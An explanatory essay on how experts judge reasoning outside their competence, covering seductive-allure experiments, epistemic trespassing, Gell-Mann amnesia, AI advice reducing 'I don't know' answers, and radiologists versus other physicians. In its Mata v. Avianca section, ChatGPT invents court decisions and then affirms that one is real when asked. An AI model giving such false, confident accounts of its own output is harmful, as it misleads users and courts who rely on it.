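A step is off-subject if the text offers it as a reason for the conclusion but it adds no support, either alone or with any combination of the other steps. When the text explains a known fact, the conclusion is the claim about why the fact holds, not the fact itself.

A reader can apply a rough version of this definition by deleting the step and seeing whether the conclusion loses support. The following example comes from an experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, and Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, reprint it. People read a list of facts that about half the population knows. Those who knew a fact greatly overestimated how many others knew it, an error called the curse of knowledge. Here are two explanations, in paraphrase:

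- **Without the extra step:** People find it hard to take up someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others.
- **With the extra step:** Brain scans trace the curse to frontal-lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take up someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others.

The brain scans show where in the brain the error arises, but not why people guess too high rather than too low. The other sentence explains this without the scans by giving a cause. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* gives the main reason why such additions are irrelevant, which is that they restate the description in the language of neuroscience.

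A false step in an explanation differs from an irrelevant one because it still bears on the question. A claim that people can never learn what others know, for example, would be wrong, but deleting it would remove some apparent support. A needless detail is harmless by comparison because nobody offers it as a cause. Readers could do without the fact that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, for instance, which the researchers use to illustrate the curse of knowledge.

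Borrowing from another field is legitimate when the borrowed material contributes to the explanation. *Reductive explanation between psychology and neuroscience* (2020) sets a demanding standard for explaining psychology through the brain: the account should show how the brain realises what psychologists describe. A more modest contribution would also pass the deletion test. For example, if people with damage to those frontal circuits made the error far more often, that would be evidence for the explanation over its rivals.

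The test has two weaknesses. If two steps establish the same thing, each looks unnecessary while the other is present, which is why the definition considers every combination of steps. The reader must also understand a step well enough to know what is lost by removing it, and a geometer reading the unit-distance proof may not understand the number theory that well.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments in which participants rated how satisfying they found explanations of 18 psychological findings, from −3 to +3. Each finding had a good and a bad explanation, both written with and without irrelevant neuroscience. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones restated it, for example by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know.

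The study included 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. According to Väth and colleagues, all three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, with average ratings across the study of 0.88 and −0.28. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who found good explanations *less* satisfying when it was included. The students' result suggests that a reader can know a field's vocabulary before being able to see when it adds nothing to an explanation.

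These experts specialized in neuroscience, the field that supplied the irrelevant material. The study had no comparison group of professionals from other fields, such as chemists or lawyers, so it can't show how professionals who know no neuroscience respond to it. The experts must also have differed from the novices in many ways besides their knowledge of the brain, such as age and practice in reading academic prose.

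Väth and colleagues repeated the study online with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high-school diploma to postdoctoral researchers, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Everyone rated up to four explanations, one of each type. Their statistical model implies that adding neuroscience to an explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 at the lowest level and 0.6 at the highest. For the 73 people with a degree in natural science, who come closest to non-task experts, the figure was about 1.1, almost no effect. But the model fits a straight line through all six levels, so this figure depends partly on how the other groups answered.

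The experts resisted irrelevant neuroscience but did less well at recognising circular explanations. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and the gap did not grow reliably with expertise. Some academics with years of experience gave a mere restatement two or three points out of three.

The choice of example also matters. In Väth and colleagues' classroom version, 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. They were not neuroscience experts, but adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. It hardly changed the bad explanation's rating. In the online study, ratings varied between the 18 findings about as much as they did between good and bad explanations, so a result from one finding may not carry over to another.

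### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) came closer to testing experts outside their competence. Kimmo Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people there were too impressed by equations. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. All had a postgraduate degree (88% a master's, 12% a doctorate), and the advertisement had asked for experience of reading research reports.

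Each participant read the abstracts of two well-regarded papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper dealt with food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, the other with the effect of a criminal record on black and white job seekers. At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

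TPP = T₀ − fT₀d_f² − fTPd_f

The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for, so deleting the sentence takes nothing away from the abstract.

On average, participants rated an abstract 4.7 points higher when it included the equation, and the size of the difference depended on their field. The intervals in the table are calculated from the standard deviations that Eriksson reports.

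| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the abstract with the equation (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The differences between fields were statistically significant (p = 0.006). People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as people who had read between 10 and 100.

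The paper's abstract lists medicine among the fields without the effect, but 16 people are too few to establish that. The interval for that group includes both no effect and an effect larger than the social scientists'. This uncertainty is unfortunate because most experiments on experts and AI advice use physicians.

Field of degree is only a rough stand-in for mathematical knowledge. Eriksson did not test anyone's mathematics and concedes that something else about the groups may explain the difference. The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and few had doctorates, so they were educated professionals rather than leading experts. They judged the quality of research, which is different from accepting a conclusion. A reader could also have taken the equation as a sign that the researchers had done additional work, which is a reasonable guess about abstracts in general,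 though wrong in this case.

### Explanations from a more basic science

Neuroscience and mathematics both have prestige, so the effect might depend on prestige alone. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether people more generally prefer explanations that refer to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. They ordered six fields from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. For each of 24 findings, they wrote good and bad explanations, each in one version that stayed within the field and another that added irrelevant information from the field below. For physics, the lowest field, the additions referred to smaller particles or more basic forces. Experts in each field confirmed that the additions explained nothing more. The versions differed in length by no more than four words.

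One finding is that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, bob faster when another male is near. The good explanation is that males defend territory and bob to threaten a rival. The version with chemistry adds that aggression is associated with raised testosterone. This is true, but it doesn't help to explain why the lizard treats another male as a rival. Testosterone might have been the answer if the question had been how a lizard's body prepares it to fight, so a reader needs to keep the exact question in mind to judge whether a step in the reasoning is off-subject.

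The participants were 147 Mechanical Turk workers and 112 psychology undergraduates, so this is evidence about lay people and students. They rated explanations with information from the lower field slightly higher than those without it (1.26 compared with 1.04 on a scale from −3 to 3). When Hopkins and colleagues analysed each field separately, only psychology showed a clearly significant advantage, and in social science the difference went the other way. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the additions raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80.

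The same three researchers later studied experts in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019). Väth and colleagues report that these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, with considerable variation. That gap of 2.2 points is much wider than the 1.2 points among the lay people and students above, though different materials could account for part of it. These experts could therefore often recognise an explanation that explained nothing, but establishing whether irrelevant information from a lower field swayed them less requires comparing their ratings with and without it.

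Other researchers have had trouble finding the wider effect. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, ran three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials and could not reproduce it. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought, and may be changing over time. *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports that a student project also failed to reproduce it (p = 0.376). However, that project found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, which had been very strong in the original study, so it may have been unable to detect the wider effect even if it exists.

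The effect of adding neuroscience to an explanation has held up better, but it is small. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal curve, the average rating with neuroscience would be higher than about 60% of ratings without it. They also found signs of publication bias, and they predict that the effect in a new study would fall between −0.22 and 0.72, so some versions of the experiment should find no effect or the opposite one. Pictures of brains have less effect than text, and *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* finds little evidence that the pictures have any special influence.

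The meta-analysis's most important result for the question of deference is that neuroscience had more effect on how satisfied participants felt, and how well they thought they understood, than on how convincing they found the text or what verdict they gave as mock jurors. Feeling that they understand may make readers stop asking questions, but it doesn't mean they accept the answer.

### Why readers like what they cannot follow

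Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, a study of 322 participants, that length and neuroscience each independently raised ratings of explanations. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why readers prefer explanations with extra science. Ease of reading can't explain it either, because technical terms usually make a text harder to read.

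*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, reports nine experiments with 6,698 lay participants. One circular explanation of why food waste in landfills adds to greenhouse gases was that the waste undergoes chemical transformations that produce those gases. Another version added that the transformations were hydrolysis and acidogenesis. Lay readers could tell that the first version left something out. When circular explanations included technical terms, readers saw fewer gaps in them and were more satisfied. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers assume the unfamiliar terms fill a gap.

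In the first experiment, replacing ordinary words with jargon in circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.40 on a seven-point scale and lowered comprehensibility by 0.48. In complete explanations, the same change lowered both. Readers therefore give jargon credit when they can see that an explanation needs something more, not whenever it appears.

Hydrolysis and acidogenesis do take place in landfills, so a chemist could fill in the missing steps from those two words. Cruz and Lombrozo tested empty terms more cleanly by inventing words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". The invented words also raised satisfaction. The illusion shrank when participants answered a follow-up question or tried to explain the phenomenon themselves.

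Lay people have some excuse for accepting jargon, because technical terms usually mean something to somebody, and a reader may treat them as a placeholder for knowledge that others have. In several of the experiments, jargon also made participants more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. It isn't known whether professionals react the same way outside their field. They might notice a gap in the explanation more often, but they might also be more willing to assume that a neighbouring science fills it, because technical terms in their own field usually fill such gaps.

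### What protects the specialists

The neuroscientists in the 2008 experiment knew the field the explanations borrowed from, probably knew a good deal of psychology, and had practice in academic argument. Any of these might have protected them. The other experiments included readers who had only some of these advantages.

| Readers | Knew the borrowed field | Knew the subject explained | Effect of the irrelevant material |
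|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience experts (2008) | Yes | Probably in part | None on bad explanations, negative on good ones |
| Neuroscience students (2008) | In part | Probably in part | Positive on bad explanations |
| Eriksson's scientists and mathematicians | Mostly | Mostly not | None detectable |
| Eriksson's humanities and social science graduates | Mostly not | Some of them | Positive |

Most of the scientists and mathematicians were judging research outside their field, since they had no training in anthropology or sociology, but many could see that the equation added nothing. The social scientists were closer to the subject and still gave the research credit for the equation. Knowing the field that the equation or term is borrowed from therefore looks like the best protection. The work on jargon suggests that this is because someone who knows what a term means can tell that it doesn't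 fill the gap in an explanation.

The evidence for this is indirect. Eriksson did not separate anthropologists and sociologists from historians or literary scholars, so knowledge of the exact subject might have helped without showing in the group average. A better experiment would give psychology explanations to neuroscientists and mathematicians, adding irrelevant neuroscience to some explanations and irrelevant mathematics to others. If resistance depends on knowing the field the irrelevant material comes from, each group should resist material from its own field and give more credit to material from the other's.

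Training in argument also seems to help people reject empty explanations, but the evidence for it is weaker. Väth and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with more scientific literacy, or who had taken science courses, were better at telling good explanations from bad. But the equation swayed Eriksson's participants despite their wide reading of research. General training also has limits when scientists come up with explanations themselves. *Historical and experimental evidence* reports two experiments with 275 scientists from top departments who had to explain unfamiliar phenomena. They gave too much weight to a thing's inherent properties and too little to outside factors.

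Padding can sway readers even when they know the field well. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, with 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers, who oversee other reviewers. All were judging work in their own field. Each saw one of ten reviews of submitted papers, either in its original form or lengthened with filler. The researchers added the filler by hand, repeating the review's own summary in other boxes, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

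Evaluators rated the padded reviews 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. On five-point scales, they also rated them 0.83 points higher for covering the required aspects and 0.25 points higher for understanding the paper. The filler added nothing false or unrelated, and anyone who compared the boxes could have noticed the repetition. Expertise helps a reader see that a technical step is unnecessary, but noticing repetition takes attention more than knowledge, and these evaluators may have been reading quickly. They also saw only one version, so they could not compare the long and short reviews.

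### From human-written texts to AI

People wrote the irrelevant material in all these experiments. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how experts judge AI-written reasoning with and without irrelevant material or padding. Applying the results to AI explanations is therefore an inference.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that medical language models can cite plausible concepts that are causally irrelevant. It compares them to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right, but if a case depends on a subtle finding in the patient's ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), the rule does not explain the correct answer even when it happens to produce it. A physician from another specialty would see nothing out of place in such an explanation.

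The nearest evidence about experts comes from specialists judging AI-written mathematical proofs in their own field. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that they consistently penalised circular reasoning and unstated assumptions, while AI judges often marked such proofs generously, treating a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements". One proof omitted a necessary assumption that a graph is connected, meaning that a path links any two of its points. The human expert gave it 0.5 out of 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, gave it 0.9 and praised its structure. Experts outside their field may have to check an explanation one sentence at a time, and could then make the same mistake. But the study did not test outsiders, and a missing assumption is the opposite of a superfluous step.

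Two further studies are relevant but do not answer the question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated AI answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and logical consistency, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the answer. Because the groups used different scales, and neither measured relevance, the study cannot show who noticed irrelevant material. *Diptych* (2026) examined an AI tool that helps music producers compare recordings. After using it, people wrote longer judgments with more technical terms, such as stereo width and compression, but expert support for those judgments did not increase to the same extent. Readers can therefore repeat technical detail from an AI as well as be impressed by it.

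The earlier results could plausibly extend to AI explanations. Many participants read short texts with no named author, so the effects do not seem to depend on a human one. Cruz and Lombrozo add that a model that has learned what people like in explanations may include jargon by default. But readers who know that an AI wrote a text may be more suspicious of it. Irrelevant material may also be harder to detect, because a language model can fit a borrowed idea to its context far better than Eriksson's equation fitted an abstract about foragers.

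A model can also draw on any field, and on several in one answer. If knowing the field an irrelevant step comes from is what protects readers, non-task experts will be protected only when they happen to know that field. An internist reading an AI's account of a skin lesion might dismiss an irrelevant remark about blood pressure but give weight to an equally irrelevant one about how pigment scatters light.

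## Whether experts know where their competence ends

An internist who gives weight to an irrelevant remark about pigment can still avoid a mistake if she recognises that she isn't competent to judge it. She can leave the question open or ask a dermatologist. If she doesn't recognise this, she thinks she has judged the reasoning herself, unlike an expert who knowingly defers, and she may tell a patient that she has checked the AI's explanation and found it sound. The patient will then probably trust the explanation more than if it had come from the AI alone, even though her check added nothing.

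### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses the title term for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert in it as someone with enough evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An outsider may lack either or both. He objects to outsiders who hold confident answers to a question, but not to those who investigate it. Laypeople can also reasonably accept an answer on an expert's word, so deference is not in itself trespassing.

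Ballantyne argues that an expert should be less sure of her answer if she knows that the question calls for evidence or skills from another field and that she lacks them. She then knows that she did not reach the answer in a reliable way, though it may still be true. Merely lacking some evidence would not be enough to lower her confidence. A mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine, for example, can ignore a second test that takes hours. An expert working outside her field is in a worse position because she has reason to think that her own field's methods are insufficient. Ballantyne leaves open how far her confidence should fall.

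Experts who trespass on another field can defend themselves by arguing that the field has nothing relevant to offer, as most people would say of astrology, or that their own evidence already settles the question. Ballantyne thinks both defences are rarely available, because outsiders are quick to dismiss research they don't know, and conclusive evidence would usually have ended the debate.

Ballantyne reviews research on learning that gives limited support to the more tempting defence, that skills transfer between fields. A physicist or an economist, for example, may feel that training in statistics and logic is useful in any subject. In one experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adapted faster than others to shooting at an underwater target at a new depth. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure.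 Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. When researchers told middle-school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old its captain was, about three quarters gave a number, though the

information given didn't determine his age.

Most of this research involved children or students, but a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg included a group close to non-task experts. He asked historians and high-school students to explain events at the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and inconsistent documents. Historians of other countries and periods did better than the students, and specialists in American history did better still. The general skill of weighing witnesses against each other transferred, but it did not replace knowledge of the subject. Ballantyne argues that this is typical, because advice such as "consider alternative explanations" is of little use to someone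 who doesn't know enough to think of any.

Levy and Varley reply in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers can appeal to their skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think trespassing is justified only if the trespasser also knows how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the other field's opinions and debates very seriously.

### A question that belongs to two fields

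Suppose an AI explains to a statistician that a cancer screening programme saves lives, on the grounds that 90% of patients whose cancer was found by screening are alive five years after diagnosis, compared with 50% of those who came to a doctor with symptoms. Ballantyne would call this a hybridized question, one that needs evidence or skills from more than one field, here statistics and oncology.

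The statistician can see that the argument fails. If a cancer kills a patient at 70, the patient survives three years after a diagnosis at 67 and eight years after a diagnosis at 62, but dies at the same age either way. She doesn't need to know oncology to notice this, because the same error can occur wherever an earlier start lengthens the interval being measured. Ballantyne can accept this, since he grants that noticing an inconsistency in what other people say may not require trespassing.

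But she would be going beyond her expertise if she concluded that the programme is useless. It might still save lives, depending on how these tumours grow and how well early treatment works. She also could not fully endorse a better argument. If the AI cited a randomised trial in which fewer of the screened patients died, she could check the randomisation and the arithmetic, but not whether the tumours in the trial resemble those that newer scanners detect.

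General skills therefore help an outsider reject a bad argument more than they help her approve a good one. She can still say that *if* the tumours are alike, the trial supports screening. Ballantyne counts such conditional claims as part of an expert's own field. She can then ask an oncologist to judge the condition, relying on the sense of whom to defer to that Levy and Varley describe. Ballantyne calls such help from a colleague an "easement", after the right to cross someone else's land. The geometer reading the unit-distance proof could likewise treat the number theory as a condition for a number theorist to check.

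### Knowledge of invented terms

This division of labour works only if experts notice that they need it. Ballantyne predicts that many won't. He cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argued that recognising a correct judgment takes the same knowledge as making one.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, tested whether people who think they know a subject claim to know things that don't exist. They asked 100 participants to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks", were invented. Participants who rated their general knowledge more highly claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

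*Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do* (Fradera, 2015) describes five studies with 570 participants in all. In one, a warning that some terms were fictitious made participants more cautious in general, but those who thought themselves knowledgeable still overclaimed more than the others, so they were probably not just trying to impress the researchers. Another study tested whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming by giving participants an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable and were more likely to claim that they knew non-existent places.

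How expert people felt predicted overclaiming, although Fradera's title refers to experts. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning later separated real from perceived expertise in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024). True experts were less likely to overclaim, while people who only thought they were experts were more likely to. Real knowledge protected people more when they also thought highly of their own expertise.

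Real experts can also overestimate how well they can explain their own subject. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. Expertise raised people's confidence beyond what their explanations justified, and writing the explanations made people aware of gaps. More educated participants judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but not on topics related to their college major. Fisher and Keil attribute this to participants not realising how much detail they had forgotten since their studies.

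Both lines of research mainly show people overestimating what they know within what they regard as their own area. In the 2015 paper, people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed about biology. Applying the results to experts outside their field is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on where the experts think their field ends. An internist who regards skin disease as part of medicine, which she knows, may feel that she recognizes an unfamiliar term. A chemist who regards number theory as foreign may be less likely to make this mistake. An easily readable explanation might also make readers feel knowledgeable, as the easy quiz did, but neither paper tested this. Fisher and Keil also studied how well people could explain things themselves, which is different from judging someone else's explanation.

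### Gell-Mann amnesia

Experts can also see how an AI performs in their own field, which might warn them about its reliability in others. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) argued in a speech that people ignore this kind of evidence when they read newspapers. A physicist, for example, finds an article about physics full of mistakes, then turns to the foreign news and reads it as if it were more reliable. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann Amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it.

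The argument is that if a source is often wrong where I can check it, and I have no reason to think it is better where I can't, I should trust it less there too. Crichton compared this to the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, which holds that a witness who is untruthful about one thing is untruthful about everything. He offered no data, and said that amnesia was the only possible explanation for readers' behaviour.

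A reader may instead remember the errors and think that the newspaper has poor science reporters and good foreign correspondents. Experts also detect fewer errors outside their field. An internist who notices three mistakes in 20 answers about diabetes and none in 20 about skin disease may remember those counts correctly but wrongly conclude that the AI is better at dermatology, because she missed its mistakes there.

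Whether the second premise is true depends on how closely the source's accuracy in one field is linked to its accuracy in another. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong in a field, with 95% of its answers right, or weak, with 60% right. Before testing it, the internist should expect 77.5% of its answers in either field to be right. She then asks one question about diabetes and gets a wrong answer. If 90% of AIs are either strong in both diabetes and dermatology or weak in both, she should now expect about 67% of its dermatology answers to be right. If only 60% are, she should expect about 75%, which is close to her original estimate.

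Successes have the same limitation. In the 60% case, no number of right answers about diabetes could justify expecting more than 81% accuracy in dermatology (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60%). With today's systems, experts may be more likely to trust an AI too much because it did well in their field than because they forgot it did badly there.

The cause of an error helps show how far it generalises. If the AI invented a reference because it had no access to a database, it may do the same in any field until it gets access. If it confused two rare diseases because little has been written about them, the error is little evidence of how it handles common ones. AI systems can also perform unevenly within one narrow subject. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked three recent models about visual details in films. All three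 correctly described the braids of a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, but none could identify the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. ChatGPT-5.5 said a scooter, Gemini 3.5 Flash said that she had no car of her own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the wrong model of Toyota. Someone who had seen neither film would have little reason to expect the second question to be harder.

No published experiment appears to have tested Gell-Mann amnesia directly in AI users. The nearest evidence is *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), in which users described how encountering false AI output had affected their trust. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. These are self-reports, and they don't compare trust in subjects the users knew with trust in subjects they didn't. Unchanged trust may also have been reasonable for users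 who already expected errors. One participant described the opposite of amnesia, saying they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about. A direct test would show some experts an AI's errors in their own field, show others its correct answers, and then compare how often each group accepted its wrong answers in other fields.

### Saying "I don't know"

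Recognising a limit to their competence matters in practice only if people act on it, for example by declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people do so in five experiments with 3,132 online participants, who were not selected for expertise. They asked each participant six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

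Participants could ask for the advice in the first four experiments and saw it automatically in the last. In three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
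| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no incentive | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, incentive | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no incentive | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, incentive | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no incentive | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, incentive | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right alone. Only the second experiment measured confidence. Without incentives, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among those with it. With incentives, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

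People were more careful when money was at stake. When they could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that incentives would do less to encourage "I don't know" when AI was available, but they found no significant difference. Even with incentives, people lost money by guessing. If the share of correct answers counts all six questions, they lost about half a cent per question without AI and about 6 cents with it in the third experiment.

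The researchers argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. They may have learned from experience that chatbots usually answer questions about films correctly, which would make it reasonable to answer rather than decline. The experiments show how badly such an expectation can mislead people when it is wrong. They don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with an AI that was usually right, or whether doing so would be appropriate.

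These studies also can't show that fluency was responsible, because no group saw the same wrong answers in clumsy prose, or from a person or a search engine. Any available answer might have had this effect. Experts could be affected more or less than the participants were. Many professions train their members to refer difficult cases to someone else, but clients also expect professionals to have an answer.

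### Mata v. Avianca

A lawsuit against the airline Avianca became a well-known example of professionals relying on AI outside their usual work. Roberto Mata sued, saying that a metal serving cart had hit him and injured his knee during a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. In March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a response that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

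Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) records what Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who wrote the response, said about his own competence. He had about 30 years' experience but said he had practised exclusively in state courts, and this case was in federal court. The legal question was whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit under the treaty. In their own memorandum, the lawyers called this a federal bankruptcy issue "with which he was completely unfamiliar". Schwartz had not used ChatGPT before. He knew of it from press reports and conversations with family members, and testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". His firm's legal database had only limited access to federal cases.

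Schwartz was facing punishment when he gave this account, so he had good reason to present his mistake as innocent, and Castel disbelieved parts of it. But Schwartz must have known that he was outside his usual practice, and he still didn't consult anyone who knew the subject. He first asked ChatGPT to argue for his client's position and then asked it for supporting cases.

Schwartz said that the cases looked real because they had case names, judges from the correct locations and legal analysis "that sounded authentic". Castel called the analysis in *Varghese*, one of these cases, "gibberish". The case began as a claim over a man's death and then became a complaint by a passenger who couldn't board an overbooked flight. It also described one person's bankruptcy under two different chapters of the bankruptcy code without explaining the change. A careful lawyer could have noticed these contradictions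 without knowing anything about the Montreal Convention. Schwartz had also searched for the full decision without finding it. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes. That was no substitute for Ballantyne's easement, because he had consulted only the program that made the mistake.

Castel sanctioned the lawyers for acting in bad faith. He had to find bad faith because the court had raised the question of sanctions itself, and careless research would not have met that standard. Nor was using AI the offense, since he wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He based his finding on the lawyers' false and misleading statements to the court and on what he called conscious avoidance. Schwartz had strong reason to suspect that two of the cases did not exist but avoided confirming it, and the lawyers kept relying on the invented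 decisions after Avianca and the court had questioned them. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions.

LoDuca had signed the response because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Castel counted it against LoDuca that he knew Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and the treaty. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and read none of the cases. He testified that he had checked the document for "flow" and for large grammatical errors.

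## Physicians judging AI advice outside their specialty

In the Avianca case, an experienced professional accepted invented material outside his usual work, but one case can't show how common this is. Medical experiments give a better idea. Researchers have shown physicians images with diagnostic advice, some of it deliberately wrong. In one experiment, specialists and physicians from other fields judged the same images.

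### The same X-rays for radiologists and other physicians

In an experiment published in 2021, Gaube and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to each diagnose eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short clinical history. Every case came with advice consisting of written findings and a primary diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both sources were described as performing as well as experts in the field.

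Each participant received correct advice in six cases and incorrect advice in two. The incorrect advice included plausible findings to support the wrong diagnosis. Participants could accept each diagnosis, accept it with a slight change, or reject it and give their own.

The physicians also rated the advice on seven-point scales for agreement, usefulness, trust and whether they would consult the source again. Wrong advice lowered the average rating by 1.00 point among radiologists and by 0.40 among the other physicians, so the other physicians noticed the difference in quality, but less than radiologists did. Labeling the advice as AI-generated lowered radiologists' ratings by about half a point but had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses.

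Among the radiologists, 27.5% followed both pieces of wrong advice and 28.3% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 41.7% followed both and 17.3% rejected both. The remaining participants must have followed one and rejected the other, so we can calculate the average rate at which each group accepted wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues report that accuracy was 40.1 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and 37.5 points higher among the others. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

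| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Discrimination (d′) | Final accuracy | Accuracy from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | 80% | 75% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 75% | 62% | 0.4 | 66% | 75% |

The non-task experts were worse than the radiologists at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, and across all eight cases they agreed with about 72% of the advice, compared with 80% among radiologists. Gaube and colleagues write that the tendency to agree was particularly strong among physicians with less task expertise, but that is true only of the wrong advice. The non-task experts would have scored nine points higher if they had accepted every diagnosis without looking at the X-ray, whereas the radiologists scored about five points higher than they would have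 by doing so.

This comparison overstates the physicians' accuracy because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even when the physician's alternative was also wrong. Stricter scoring would lower both groups' accuracy, and probably lower the non-task experts' more. However, the comparison treats all errors as equally harmful.

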